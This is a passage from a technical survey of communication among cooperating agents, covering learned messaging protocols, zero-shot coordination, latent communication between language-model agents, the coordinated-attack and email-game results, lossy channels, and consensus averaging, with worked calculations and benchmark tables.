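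Averaging loses information about individual messages, since teammates who send 0, 0 and 9 produce the same average as teammates who send 3, 3 and 3. Many of the messages that the cars learned to send were close to zero. Sukhbaatar and colleagues suspect this was because the cars shared one channel and would drown each other out if they all talked at once.

Singh, Jain and Sukhbaatar (2018), in *Learning when to Communicate at Scale in Multiagent Cooperative and Competitive Tasks*, let agents fall silent. (This is Amanpreet Singh, not the Singh who criticised theories of group intentions.) Their system, IC3Net, multiplies each agent's state by a gate gₖ before averaging:

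cⱼ = (1/(J − 1)) × C Σ gₖhₖ,

where gₖ is 1 if agent k speaks and 0 if it does not, and C is a learned matrix. A yes-or-no gate has no useful gradient, so agents learn it by trial and error, while gradients still shape what they say. Each agent also receives its own reward instead of a team average.

When IC3Net's agents searched a grid for a stationary prey, competing searchers communicated while looking and stopped once they had found it. The prey could also communicate, but it was rewarded for staying hidden and learned to keep quiet. Cooperating searchers communicated almost all the time, and the researchers suggest fixing the gate open for such teams. This fits Pynadath and Tambe's theorem, since IC3Net does not penalise messages and a cooperative team therefore gains nothing from silence. IC3Net is better evidence that competing agents can learn when to withhold messages than that a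 cooperative team can learn to send fewer. *When to Communicate* (2026) objects that the gate is a black box, trained on reward with no explicit measure of uncertainty or of how far the agents' beliefs differ. STEAM's rule, by contrast, explicitly considers the chance that a teammate does not already know the information.

In a search-and-rescue team, a report of smoke matters to the firefighter and hardly at all to the bomb-disposal robot. Das, Gervet and colleagues (2018), in *TarMAC*, give each message two parts: a signature kᵢ, which describes whom it is for, and a value vᵢ, which is the content. Each receiver j computes a query qⱼ that describes what it needs. It then scores each message by how well the signature matches the query, turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, and takes the weighted sum of the values:

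αⱼ = softmax(qⱼ·k₁/√d, …, qⱼ·k_N/√d), cⱼ = Σ αⱼᵢvᵢ,

where d is the length of the signature. If three messages score 2, 0 and 0, for example, the receiver gives the first about 79% of the weight and the others about 11% each. Nobody tells the agents what signatures should mean. When one agent passed a blue square, another that was looking for blue began to attend to its messages. Addressing helped only when needs differed. On the larger map, four agents who all wanted red succeeded 89.5% of the time with addressing and with plain averaging alike, but when they wanted three different colours, addressing raised success from 82.4% to 85.8%.

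The next table compares the two newer systems with averaging and the best team without messages. Higher percentages and fewer steps are better.

| Test | No messages | Averaged messages | Newer system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten searchers find a prey | 75.0 steps | 76.5 steps | IC3Net, 52.4 steps |
| Exploring in the game StarCraft | 35.4% | 9.2% | IC3Net, 64.2% |
| Combat in StarCraft | 74.6% | 88.0% | IC3Net, 87.4% |
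| Four junctions, cars see only their own position | 47.0% | 50.2% | IC3Net, 72.4% |
| Four junctions, cars see nearby squares | 74.1% | 78.9% | TarMAC, 97.1% |
| Four robots find a fireplace in a 3D house | 62.1% | 64.3% | TarMAC, 68.9% |

The percentages for the two junction tests are not comparable, because the cars could see more in one than in the other. Singh and colleagues fixed the gate open in their junction test, so learned silence cannot explain IC3Net's gain there. They credit the individual rewards, which let each car learn from its own mistakes. CommNet, which averages messages, did worse than no communication in StarCraft exploration, and the researchers think this is because its agents tend to gather and search together.

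TarMAC scored highest at the junction when the cars exchanged two rounds of messages before each move; with one round it scored 84.6%. Message size mattered much less, and a value of one number did almost as well as one of 64. Addressing does not save bandwidth, since every agent still broadcasts to everyone, as Sun and colleagues point out. TarMAC performed poorly or failed to train in some of the experiments in *Minimizing Communication while Maximizing Performance in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2021), and a version that weighed each message independently did better.

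### What the training takes for granted

DIAL, CommNet and TarMAC need central training. DIAL passes gradients from one agent to another, CommNet trains the team as one large network, and TarMAC uses a critic, a network that evaluates the agents during training using all their states and actions. Engineers can do this in a simulator and then deploy the agents separately, but it is harder for cars from competing manufacturers.

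Agents can sometimes learn to communicate without centralized training. In *Autotelic Reinforcement Learning in Multi-Agent Environments*, Nisioti, Masquil and colleagues (2022) trained two agents separately, each on its own reward. Before each round, one agent chose a goal and sent a symbol, which the other used to choose its own goal. Each agent kept its own table linking goals to symbols and updated it based on its own results. The agents came to pursue the same goals and did as well as a centrally trained pair. But the experiment used only two agents, a fixed set of goals and one symbol per round, so the agents needed only a small code.

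Training with gradients also requires a channel that delivers numbers intact. The noise in DIAL is mild and of a known kind, but a radio may lose a message altogether, so some researchers train with dropped messages. A hostile sender may also forge a message. Bandwidth is another problem. A TarMAC message contains a 16-number signature and a 32-number value, or 1,536 bits at 32-bit precision, and every agent sends one at every step, while the prisoners' switch carries one bit. *Learning Efficient Communication Protocols for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) warns that such overhead can cancel the benefit of a learned protocol.

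Most of these systems also assume one reward for the whole team, although IC3Net does not. All of them are normally tested with the partners they trained with. Recent work has relaxed some of the conditions. For example, *Learning Communication Skills in Multi-task Multi-agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) presents a method that learns one protocol for several tasks with different team sizes and outperforms methods without messages. However, a protocol that works across tasks may still fail between agents that did not train together.

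### The lever game and cross-play

Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, use a game for two players who cannot communicate to show a drawback of training agents together. Each player pulls one of ten levers. If they pull the same lever, they get its payoff, and otherwise nothing. Nine levers pay 1.0, and one pays 0.9.

The usual method, self-play, trains the two players together. They settle on one of the nine better levers and earn 1.0 every time. A pair trained separately may settle on a different lever. Players from different pairs choose the same lever one time in nine on average, so their average reward is 1/9, or about 0.11.

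Other-play trains agents for that meeting. It shuffles the labels of the nine equal levers separately for each player in every training round. A player that favours one of the nine now matches its partner only one time in nine, so it earns 0.11 on average in training too. Both players can still identify the lever that pays 0.9, because it is the only one of its kind, and they learn to pull it. Self-play maximises J(π₁, π₂), the pair's expected score, whereas other-play maximises the average of J(π₁, φ(π₂)) over all relabellings φ that leave the game unchanged.

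| Training | Score with own partner | Score with a separately trained partner |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 1.0 | 0.11 |
| Other-play | 0.9 | 0.9 |

The last column gives the cross-play scores. Other-play scores 0.1 less than self-play with a familiar partner but 0.79 more with a stranger. Choosing the odd lever would be better with a stranger as long as its reward was more than 1/9. If all ten levers gave a reward of 1.0, separately trained players could score no more than 0.1 on average, because they would have no way to tell the levers apart.

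Agents that learn a code choose among equally good options, since "1 means left" works as well as "1 means right". Chauhan and Bera's simulated robots, which mostly failed in cross-play, had learned codes of this kind. Hu and colleagues tested other-play on the card game Hanabi, in which players see everyone's cards except their own and give one another limited hints about colour or number. Swapping the colours leaves the game unchanged, so other-play shuffled them during training. Without other-play, a method called SAD scored 23.97 out of 25 with its own partner and 2.52 in cross-play. In one cross-play pair, an agent hinted a certain colour to mean "discard your first card", but its partner took this to mean "play your second card". Adding other-play raised the cross-play score to 15.32. Also training the agents to predict whether their cards were playable raised it to 22.07, with no loss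 in self-play.

Twenty members of a board-game club then played with two of the programs. They averaged 15.75 points with the other-play program and 9.15 with one trained by self-play. That self-play program had scored 20.99 in cross-play with programs that differed from it only in the random numbers used in training, so a good score with near-copies did not predict a good score with people. *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* (2026) examines this weakness by testing how well such methods work when the implementation changes.

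Other-play needs the designer to list the symmetries, and it leaves other arbitrary choices open. For example, some of Hu and colleagues' agents still learned to use any colour hint to mean "play your fifth card". *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) proved that the method can also produce several best solutions that are incompatible with each other, and added a rule for choosing among them. Agents can instead use a convention that people already share. *A MARL Centered Reference Architecture for Large Language Model Augmentation* (2026) describes work in which agents learned to describe what they saw in human language, and then coordinated better with new partners than agents that had invented their own signals.

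### Language models that exchange vectors

Language-model agents already share a human language, so they don't have to invent a code. Some researchers nevertheless want them to stop using it with one another. An agent writing a message has to turn its internal state into words, and the next agent has to turn the words back into an internal state. In latent communication, the sender passes on some of its internal state directly, as lists of numbers.

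A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, every layer of the model computes a key and a value and stores them. To produce the next token, each layer compares a query with the stored keys and takes a weighted mix of the values, as a TarMAC agent does with its teammates' messages. This store is called the KV cache, and everything the model writes next depends on the earlier text through it. *Agent Primitives* (2026) uses this fact to join two agents:

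1. Agent A works on its part of the task, which fills its cache.
2. The program joins A's cache to the cache of agent B's instructions, layer by layer, and renumbers the positions so that they form one sequence.
3. B continues from the joined cache, much as if it had done A's reading and reasoning itself.

This works directly only if both agents run the same model. *Enabling Agents to Communicate Entirely in Latent Space* (2025) describes another method, Interlat, which sends less. It collects the output of the sender's last layer for each token, passes it through a small trained adapter and inserts it into the receiver's input where words would normally go. A third method, CIPHER, sends a blend of word vectors. If the sender assigns a 60% probability to "left" and 40% to "right", it has to choose one when writing text, but the blend can convey its uncertainty.

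The main argument for latent channels is that they can carry more information. *Beyond tokens* puts one token at no more than about 17 bits, whereas an internal state of 4,096 32-bit numbers takes up about 131,000. But capacity is a poor guide to usefulness, as TarMAC's single number showed. *Beyond tokens* also cautions that a larger message can even harm the receiver if the two models' internal states are misaligned.

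The second argument is speed, and here the survey gives a condition. A transfer saves time only if

t_saved > t_setup + S/B + t_align + t_inject,

where t_saved is the writing and reading time avoided, S is the size of the payload, B is the speed of the link, and the other terms are the times needed to start the transfer, convert the state and insert it. Consider a model with 32 layers that stores 4,096 numbers for keys and as many for values in each layer, at two bytes a number. Its cache takes about half a megabyte per token, or 524 megabytes for a thousand tokens, while the same text takes a few kilobytes. Suppose that text would cost the agents two seconds of writing and reading. A link that carries 1,250 megabytes a second moves the cache in 0.4 seconds, but one that carries 125 takes 4.2 seconds, and text is faster. Compression can change this. *KVMARK* (2026) describes a method that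 keeps only 10–20% of the positions, which would cut the slow transfer to between 0.4 and 0.8 seconds.

Different models need a translator to communicate through their caches. An early translator, Cache-to-Cache, converts the cache token by token, so both models must be reading the same text, which is rarely true of agents with different jobs. *Latent Cache Flow* (Rossi, Raghunath and Wu, 2026) instead sends a summary of what the receiver lacks. Its adapter takes 13 megabytes, against 956 for Cache-to-Cache, and when the two models had different material, the method ran 8.5 times faster than communicating in text. A denser translator in *See What I See, Know What I Think* (2026) beat both text and Cache-to-Cache in 33 of 36 combinations of task and model pair when the receiver lacked the sender's context, although all the models were from the Qwen3 family.

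The evidence on accuracy is mixed. According to *KVMARK*, LatentMAS, which passes whole caches between copies of one model, outperformed text on mathematics, common-sense and programming tests without any extra training. But *Augment the Cache, Replace the Activation* (2026) cites a controlled study in which a latent channel matched text but never exceeded it. Even when scores improve, the receiver may not have used the content of the message, a possibility that *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?* (2026) and *Draft-KV* (2026) set out to test. Trained channels also may not transfer to new tasks. *Hidden Messages Between Diffusion Language Model Agents* (2026) found no detectable benefit from reusing a channel on tasks it had not been trained for.

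People cannot read these vector messages without special tools. With a text log, an engineer can find where a team went wrong and an auditor can see what the agents told one another. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) treats this loss of readability as a tradeoff for the extra bandwidth, since a shared language also serves bystanders. Some designs keep some readable text. Agents using *HyLaT* (2026) send text and vectors together, and *Beyond tokens* recommends adding a short readable statement to the latent detail wherever people must check the exchange. The statement helps only if it agrees with the vectors, so the survey calls for a technical link between the two. *Dual-Cache Latent Space Communication between Heterogeneous Language Models* (2026) notes that deployed teams of language models still coordinate in natural language.

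## Lost and delayed messages

A code is useful only if messages arrive in time, but fading radio signals and congested networks can lose or delay them. In 1978, the database researcher Jim Gray described the basic difficulty in a puzzle called coordinated attack.

### Two generals and a messenger

Two divisions of an army camp on two hills, with the enemy in the valley between them. They will win if both attack at the same time, but a division that attacks alone will lose. The generals have no plan yet, and neither will attack unless he is sure the other will too. They can communicate only by a messenger, who normally needs an hour to cross the valley but may get lost or be captured.

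General A sends the message "attack at dawn" to General B, and it arrives. B now knows the plan, but A does not know that B knows it. B realises that A will hold back for this reason, so B sends the messenger back with an acknowledgement. When it arrives, A knows that B knows the plan. But B cannot tell whether the acknowledgement arrived, so B still cannot count on A to attack. If A acknowledges the acknowledgement, A has the same doubt. Each delivered message adds one level of knowledge but leaves its sender unsure whether it arrived.

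Halpern and Moses give a short proof that no other exchange does better. With no messages delivered, B has not heard of the plan, so a joint attack is impossible. Suppose that k delivered messages are not enough but k + 1 are. The general who sent the last message attacks without knowing whether it arrived, and so would also attack if it had not. The scheme must guarantee that both attack or neither does, so the other general must attack even without the last message. Therefore k messages were enough, which contradicts the assumption.

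The proof assumes that each general follows a fixed rule based on what he has seen and heard, and that neither attacks if no message ever arrives. Without the second assumption, the generals could have agreed beforehand to attack at dawn whatever happened. Under these assumptions, neither general attacks even on a night when every message gets through, because the messenger might have failed to arrive.

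### Why the generals need common knowledge

Halpern and Moses explain the puzzle with two theorems. One is that agents guaranteed to act together must have common knowledge that they are doing so. Suppose the generals follow a scheme in which they always attack together or not at all. When A attacks, he would also attack in every other situation that looks the same to him, and B would attack in all of those too. So A knows that both are attacking, and B knows it by the same reasoning. Because this holds every time they attack, each also knows that the other knows it, and so on without end.

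The other theorem covers channels that do not guarantee delivery. On such a channel, all messages from some point on might be lost, and an agent that hears nothing cannot rule out that all its own messages were lost. Halpern and Moses prove that a fact can then become common knowledge only if it would have done so without any messages. For example, if the generals share a perfect clock, it becomes common knowledge at five o'clock that it is five o'clock, but no messenger can make the attack common knowledge.

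Together the theorems imply that generals who insist on a guarantee never attack. The muddy children needed only a finite number of levels of "everyone knows", one for each muddy child. The generals can reach any finite level if enough messages arrive, but no finite level is enough for them.

The second theorem also holds when every message is sure to arrive but may be arbitrarily late. Even a short, known limit on the delay may not make common knowledge possible. Suppose Alice sends Bob a message that does not mention the time, and both know that it will arrive either at once or after exactly one second. Alice has to wait one second before she knows that Bob has it. Bob cannot tell which delay occurred, so he has to wait a second after receiving the message before he knows that Alice knows this. Alice doesn't know when Bob received it, so she has to wait another second before she knows that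 he has reached this point. Each further level of "Alice knows that Bob knows" takes another second, and common knowledge requires infinitely many levels, so they never reach it. The same would be true if the longer delay were a nanosecond.

The obstacle here is uncertainty about the delay, not its length. If the message always took exactly one second, it would be common knowledge one second later that Alice had sent it. A timestamp would also create common knowledge if Alice and Bob shared one clock. But real clocks differ slightly and real delays vary, so Halpern and Moses conclude that, strictly speaking, no practical system can gain common knowledge. People can't either, since the muddy children do not all take in their father's words at exactly the same instant.

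### Weaker forms that agents can reach

Computers and people nevertheless coordinate all the time. One explanation in *Common knowledge revisited* (Fagin, Halpern and colleagues, 1996) is that a less detailed picture of time is often good enough. Suppose each child takes between 8 and 10 milliseconds to understand the father, and he waits for every answer before asking again. The children will give the same answers as if they had all heard him at once, so a designer can safely treat his announcement as common knowledge unless the children have to answer at exactly the same moment.

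The other explanation is that most tasks need less than perfect simultaneity. Halpern and Moses define weaker versions of common knowledge to match.

| State of knowledge | Joint action it supports | A channel that provides it |
|---|---|---|
| Common knowledge | All act at the same instant | Messages take an exactly known time, or the agents share one clock |
| Common knowledge within a time bound ε | All act at most ε apart | Every message reaches all agents within ε of one another |
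| Eventual common knowledge | If one acts, all the others do at some time | Every message arrives, however late |
| Timestamped common knowledge | Each acts when its own clock shows time T | Delays have a known limit, and clocks differ by at most a known amount |

Suppose two warehouse robots must lift a crate together. Their clocks differ by at most one second, and every message arrives within two seconds. At 10:00:00 on its own clock, one robot sends the message "lift at 10:00:03". The other is sure to have it by the time its own clock shows 10:00:03, even if that clock runs a second ahead. Each robot lifts when its own clock shows 10:00:03, so they lift at most one second apart, which is good enough if the crate can tilt a little.

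These weaker forms solve the problem of delayed messages, but not of lost ones. If delivery within an hour were certain, A could send the order and attack at once, and B could attack on receiving it, at most an hour later. Halpern and Moses show that when the messenger may never arrive, the generals cannot even guarantee that if one attacks, the other will attack eventually.

An agent can also act as though it had common knowledge as soon as it sends or receives a message. Halpern and Moses consider this safe if nothing the agents later observe could contradict the assumption. STEAM's helicopter pilots do something similar when they broadcast that an activity is over and carry on as if everyone had heard. The risk is in the short interval before the message arrives. Distributed databases have the same weakness, because their sites record a transaction at slightly different times and their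 records disagree in between.

If the generals accept a high probability instead of a guarantee, they can attack. Fagin and colleagues mention several probabilistic versions of common knowledge. One of the best known is common p-belief, which Dov Monderer and Dov Samet defined in 1989. A fact is common p-belief when everyone believes it with probability at least p, everyone believes with probability at least p that everyone does, and so on. Suppose A sends a single message over a channel that loses 1% of messages. If it arrives, B is certain that it did, A is 99% sure, and both know this about each other, so they have common p-belief that it arrived, with p = 0.99. Whether this is good enough to act on depends on the payoffs and, surprisingly, on how many confirmations follow.

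### The electronic mail game

Rubinstein (1989), in *The Electronic Mail Game*, studied two players who come very close to common knowledge. Each chooses between a joint action, which is right on a good day, and a safe action, which is right on a bad day. In the payoffs below, M is a gain and L is a larger loss.

| | Good day | Bad day |
|---|---|---|
| Both choose the joint action | M each | 0 each |
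| Both choose the safe action | 0 each | M each |
| They choose differently | −L for the one who chose the joint action, 0 for the other | −L for the one who chose the joint action, 0 for the other |

Only Alice learns whether the day is good. If it is, her computer sends Bob an e-mail. Bob's computer automatically confirms receipt, hers confirms the confirmation, and so on until a message gets lost. Each message has a small probability e of getting lost. Each player then sees how many messages their own computer has sent and chooses an action. The players never choose the joint action, even after fifty messages, when it seems both should be confident enough to do so.

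1. On a bad day Alice's computer sends nothing. She plays safe, since that can't do worse than the joint action.
2. If Bob's computer has sent nothing, either the day is bad or it is good and Alice's first message got lost. With the figures in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rubinstein's Proof*, the probabilities of these cases are 0.51 and 0.49e. The bad day is much more likely, and Alice plays safe on it, so Bob plays safe too.
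3. Suppose Alice's computer has sent one message and received no reply. Either her message got lost, with probability e, or it arrived and Bob's reply got lost, with probability (1 − e)e. The chance that her own message got lost is therefore e / (e + (1 − e)e) = 1/(2 − e), which is more than half. In that case Bob plays safe. Even if he would choose the joint action in the other case, she can expect at most ((1 − e)M − L)/(2 − e) from the joint action. This is negative, and playing safe brings 0.
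4. If Bob's computer has sent one message and heard nothing more, he is in the same position. His reply probably got lost, and if so, Alice plays safe. The argument then passes back to Alice with two messages, to Bob with two, and so on.

With e = 0.01, M = 1 and L = 2, a player who hears no reply assigns a probability of 50.25% to its own last message having been lost. The expected payoff of the joint action is then at most −0.51, however many earlier messages arrived. A more reliable network does not help, because this probability approaches one half as e shrinks but never falls below it.

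According to *Faulty Communication*, the conclusion still holds when the game has more realistic timing, and when it has more than two players who meet in public but never all at once.

### The same game for a team

If Alice plays safe but her message arrived and Bob chooses the joint action, he loses L and she loses nothing. A cooperative team has one score, so its members would share the loss. *A Computer Scientist Looks at Game Theory* (Halpern, 2018) makes this point about the generals, who are on the same side and are playing against whatever controls the messenger.

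Suppose, then, that a mismatch costs both players L, and that Bob chooses the joint action whenever he has received Alice's first message. Alice has sent it and heard nothing back. Her message got lost with probability 1/(2 − e) and arrived with probability (1 − e)/(2 − e), so she can expect the following:

- from the joint action, ((1 − e)M − L)/(2 − e);
- from the safe action, −(1 − e)L/(2 − e).

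The joint action is better by ((1 − e)M − eL)/(2 − e). This difference is positive whenever M is greater than eL/(1 − e), or roughly when the gain exceeds the message loss rate times the loss from a mismatch. With e = 0.01 and L = 2, any gain above about 0.02 is enough. Alice is as unsure about her message as before, but holding back no longer avoids the loss. With these figures, the chance of a mismatch is 50.25% if she goes ahead and 49.75% if she holds back, and only going ahead can bring the gain.

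Bob's rule is sensible too, because he knows that Alice will choose the joint action if he has received the message, and the day is probably bad if he has not. On a good day the pair can expect (1 − e)M − eL, or 0.97 with M = 1, compared with 0 if they always play safe.

The paradox therefore depends on separate payoffs, but a shared payoff does not guarantee the better result. If Bob always plays safe, Alice should too, so a team could still end up with the worse result. Its members have to choose the better rule together beforehand, as members of a Dec-POMDP team can.

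The paradox also depends on the automatic replies. Suppose the payoffs are separate again, but Alice's computer sends one message and Bob's never replies. Alice then learns nothing from the lack of a reply, so she is still 99% sure that Bob has the message. Her expected payoff from the joint action is 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 2 = 0.97, so she takes it. *Coordination in an email game without "almost common knowledge"* reaches a similar conclusion with a mediator who informs both players symmetrically. The players can choose the riskier action if the failure rate is below a limit that depends on the payoffs.

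This is consistent with Halpern and Moses, because the team still has no guarantee of acting together, and Alice will act alone on one good day in a hundred.

### Copies, confirmations and timeouts

Teams can use extra messages for confirmations or for copies, with very different effects. Suppose the channel loses 10% of messages independently, a successful joint action is worth 1 and a mismatch is worth −2. Under each of the first three rules below, the sender of the last required message acts after sending it, and the receiver acts if it arrives. With copies, the receiver acts if at least one arrives.

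| Rule | Both act | One acts alone | Neither acts | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One message | 90.0% | 10.0% | 0% | 0.700 |
| A message and a confirmation | 81.0% | 9.0% | 10.0% | 0.630 |
| A message, a confirmation and a reply to it | 72.9% | 8.1% | 19.0% | 0.567 |
| Three copies of one message | 99.9% | 0.1% | 0% | 0.997 |

Each required confirmation is another message that can be lost and stop the team from acting, and it only slightly reduces the risk that one agent acts alone. If the team requires n messages in a row, its expected score is (1 − e)ⁿ⁻¹ × ((1 − e)M − eL), where e is the chance that a message is lost, M is the score for acting together and L is the cost of a mismatch. This score shrinks with every message added. If the sender instead sends several copies of one message, harm is done only if all the copies are lost, which happens to three copies once in a thousand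 times when e = 0.1. Copies also make riskier actions worthwhile. If M were 1 and a mismatch cost 100, the team would do better to stay safe than to rely on one message, but three copies would bring an expected score of about 0.9.

Confirmations are useful for telling the sender when to stop resending. The sender transmits a message and sends it again if no confirmation arrives within a fixed time, called a timeout. If the channel loses 10% of messages in each direction, a message and its confirmation both get through 81% of the time, so the sender needs about 1.23 attempts on average. The receiver can act on the first copy that arrives, but each message needs a number so that the receiver does not treat a second copy of "move one pallet" as a new order.

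A sender that relies on a timeout can't tell whether a message is lost or just slow. If the timeout is shorter than the usual round trip, the sender keeps resending messages that have already arrived, which adds to congestion. If it is too long, the replacement for a lost message may arrive too late for the receiver to act on it.

Silence can also serve as a confirmation. Suppose A repeats an order every minute until B's confirmation arrives. If B then hears nothing for ten minutes, either A has the confirmation or the channel has lost ten messages in a row. If each message independently has a 10% chance of being lost, the chance of losing all ten is one in ten billion. But if a storm has cut the link, all ten will be lost, and B will wrongly conclude that A has the confirmation. Halpern doubts that engineers can usually state loss probabilities, because congestion causes many failures and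 is extremely hard to predict.

Even a rough estimate of the loss rate helps to decide whether a message is worth sending. In the earlier example of two searchers, each message reduced the team's score by 0.2, and the team did best when the searcher who saw the casualty sent a message only if the casualty was in the right-hand room, the less likely place. If the channel loses a share e of messages, sending one raises the expected score by 1 − e before the 0.2 deduction, because without a message the partner goes left. The message is therefore still worth sending as long as e is below 80%. The team's expected score falls from 0.98 to 0.98 − 0.1e, or 0.97 with 10% loss. The partner can no longer tell whether silence means that the casualty is on the left or that a message was lost, but the score falls only slightly because the usual case needs no message.

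### Plans that need little talk

A team can also choose a plan that still works if the channel fails. Karabag, Neary and Topcu (2022), in *Planning Not to Talk*, consider two robots that must reach their targets without coming too close to each other. Each sees only its own position. They can both take a short route through a lower valley, where they have to take turns, or one can take an upper valley beside a lake, where it may fall in. The robots do better sharing the short route if they can talk and taking separate routes if they cannot.

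When communication fails, the robots use a method called imaginary play:

1. Each robot starts from the last positions it received and simulates its teammate, using the shared plan and a model of how robots move.
2. It chooses a joint action from the shared plan for its real position and the teammate's imagined one.
3. It carries out its own part of that action and simulates the teammate's next move.
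4. If communication returns, it replaces the imagined position with the real one.

Imaginary play works badly when a plan makes each robot's behaviour depend heavily on the other's. Karabag and colleagues measure this dependence with total correlation:

C = H(X₁) + … + H(X_N) − H(X),

where Xᵢ is the path of agent i, X is the combined path of the whole team, and H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. If the agents' paths are independent, C is 0. They prove that the probability of success without communication is at least

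v − √(1 − e⁻ᶜ),

where v is the probability of success with full communication, and e is here the mathematical constant 2.718…, not a loss rate. This holds even when the availability of the channel depends on where the agents have been, for example when a mountain blocks the signal.

Suppose the two searchers at the casualty plan to toss one coin together and take the casualty to the north or south door accordingly. Each path alone is as uncertain as a coin toss, and so is the pair of paths, so C = ln 2, or about 0.69. With communication they always agree, and the formula gives a lower bound of 29% on their success rate without it. They would actually succeed half the time, since each would toss its own coin, so the bound is loose. If they always go north instead, C is 0 and losing the channel does not lower their success rate.

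Karabag and colleagues designed an algorithm that looks for plans with a high chance of success, short paths and low total correlation. They compared its plan with one that maximised success assuming communication would always work.

| Plan | Success with full communication | Success with none |
|---|---|---|
| Assumes communication | 99% | 82% |
| Reduces dependence | 97% | 97% |

The plan that assumes communication sends both robots through the lower valley, and the other sends them through different valleys. The second plan does two percentage points worse when the channel works and fifteen better when it does not. If failures are independent at each step, the first plan's performance starts to drop significantly only when communication fails at more than about 40% of steps. The choice between the plans therefore depends on how unreliable the channel is likely to be.

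The paper is inconsistent about how much the algorithm reduced the dependence. The new plan's total correlation is one fifth of the other's in the abstract but a thousandth of it in the results section. The discrepancy does not affect the success rates. A bigger limitation is that the algorithm works with every combination of the agents' positions, so it would quickly become impractical as teams grow. It also needs an accurate model of how each agent moves and assumes that one agent's moves do not affect another's.

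### Training with lost and late messages

Agents can learn to cope with an unreliable channel during training. In message dropout, the training program randomly deletes some messages before they reach the receiver. A receiver that always got its partner's position might not learn to act sensibly without it. With dropout, it also has to learn to act on its own observations when the message is missing, and the training signal rewards the sender for repeating important information. If the channel drops messages too often, though, the receiver may learn to ignore them altogether.

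Late messages need different treatment from lost ones because they contain information that was once correct. If a teammate moves up to one square per step and its last report is five steps old, it may be anywhere within five squares of the reported position. A designer can add delays during training and give the receiver the age of each message. The receiver can then learn to rely less on old reports or to estimate where the teammate has gone. Without the age, it has to treat fresh and old reports the same way.

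These methods prepare agents for the losses and delays that the designer included. Agents trained with scattered message losses may do badly when a link fails for a minute. In *AgentComm-Bench*, Bansal and Gangwani (2026) list methods that learn to work with limited bandwidth, packet loss or delayed actions, but note that each deals with only one kind of failure.

### AgentComm-Bench

Bansal and Gangwani's benchmark tests teams of four simulated agents under six kinds of communication failure. In the navigation task, a coordinator repeatedly tells each agent which square of a 20-by-20 grid to visit next, and each agent has three squares to reach in 50 steps. The agents reached 96.7% of their squares over a perfect channel and 3.6% without messages, when they moved at random. The table shows the results at the worst setting of each failure for agents that send each message once.

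| Failure | Worst setting | Squares reached |
|---|---|---|
| Latency | Messages arrive 500 milliseconds late | 65.8% |
| Packet loss | 80% of messages lost | 10.0% |
| Bandwidth collapse | No capacity left | 3.6% |
| Asynchronous updates | Agents' information up to 10 steps out of step | 52.2% |
| Stale memory | No refresh for 20 steps | 2.5% |
| Conflicting sensor evidence | 40% of observations corrupted | about 49% |

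The last figure follows from the 68.4% average drop that Bansal and Gangwani report across the six failures. The bandwidth result is expected, since a channel with no capacity carries no messages. The stale memory result is more informative, because performance collapsed abruptly once agents had gone about eight steps without a refresh.

The other two tasks show that bad messages can be worse than none. In one, agents combined what they saw into a single list of objects. They scored 95.8 out of 100 on a measure of accuracy with or without messages, but stale or conflicting messages cut the score to 14.0. The list included any object that any agent reported, so false reports accumulated. Lost and late messages did no harm, because each agent could already see what it needed. In the other task, agents searched for hidden targets and found 26.8% of them with messages and 20.7% without. With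 messages and stale memory, they found only roughly 9%. Bansal and Gangwani suggest a "circuit breaker" that makes agents stop using messages when the channel degrades.

They also tested ResilientComm, which sends two copies of every message. In navigation, its benefit depended heavily on losses being independent.

| Average loss | Type of loss | One copy | Two copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | Independent | 55.0% | 86.1% |
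| 40% | In bursts | 58.3% | 68.3% |
| 80% | Independent | 10.0% | 21.9% |
| 80% | In bursts | 8.3% | 17.5% |

At 40% loss, the second copy added 31 percentage points when losses were independent but only 10 when they came in bursts, because both copies usually fell into the same bad period. Sending the copies at different times should help. The benchmark does not model the extra congestion that copies can cause.

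When Bansal and Gangwani allowed both methods the same number of bits, sending two copies did much worse. They halved the length of each copy to make room, so the agents could no longer learn about half the squares and reached 34.2% of their targets even when no messages were lost. This result reflects the message format more than copying. Each message uses 400 32-bit numbers, one for each square, but nine bits are enough to name any of 400 squares, so two copies of a nine-bit message would have fitted easily.

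The navigation scores also look low for agents with any memory. The coordinator sends an agent's target at every step, so an agent that kept heading for its last known target would need to receive only one message each time the target changed. Even at 80% loss, the chance of missing ten messages in a row is about 11%. Bansal and Gangwani describe ResilientComm as falling back on the last message received, yet it reached only 21.9% of targets at that loss rate. The scores are therefore probably a poor guide to how much message loss would affect a well-designed robot.

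The tests also use only agents that follow hand-written rules, so the results do not show how well learned policies cope. Because of the simple format, three of the methods scored the same in navigation, including one that compressed its messages and one that sent them only when they seemed informative. The benchmark can, however, test a team quickly under many conditions, since the whole set of about 30,000 runs takes under five minutes on one processor. Bansal and Gangwani recommend that researchers report results with 20% and 50% packet loss, with delays of 100 and 300 milliseconds, and with at least one other failure relevant to the task. They estimate typical losses between robots at 5–30% and typical delays at 50–500 milliseconds, so the recommended settings are much closer to ordinary wireless conditions than the extremes in the table.

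## False messages and faulty agents

A message can arrive on time over a perfect channel and still be wrong because a sensor is stuck, a program has a bug, or an intruder has taken over an agent to mislead the others. A shared reward removes the motive to lie only from agents that work as designed.

### Agreement by averaging

Robot teams often have to agree on a number, such as a heading, a speed or the position of a meeting point. In a common method, each robot repeatedly tells its neighbours (the robots it can talk to directly) its current value, and then moves that value part of the way towards theirs. Olfati-Saber, Fax and Murray (2007), in *Consensus and Cooperation in Networked Multi-Agent Systems*, write the rule as

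xᵢ(k+1) = xᵢ(k) + ε × Σ (xⱼ(k) − xᵢ(k)), summed over every neighbour j of agent i,

where xᵢ(k) is agent i's value after k rounds and ε is the step size. They prove that all the values approach a common one if two conditions hold:

- information can travel from every agent to every other, if necessary through agents in between;
- ε is above 0 and below 1/Δ, where Δ is the largest number of neighbours that any agent has.

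If every link works in both directions, the common value is the average of the starting values. The limit on the step size prevents overshooting. For example, two robots that used a step of 1 would swap values in every round and never agree.

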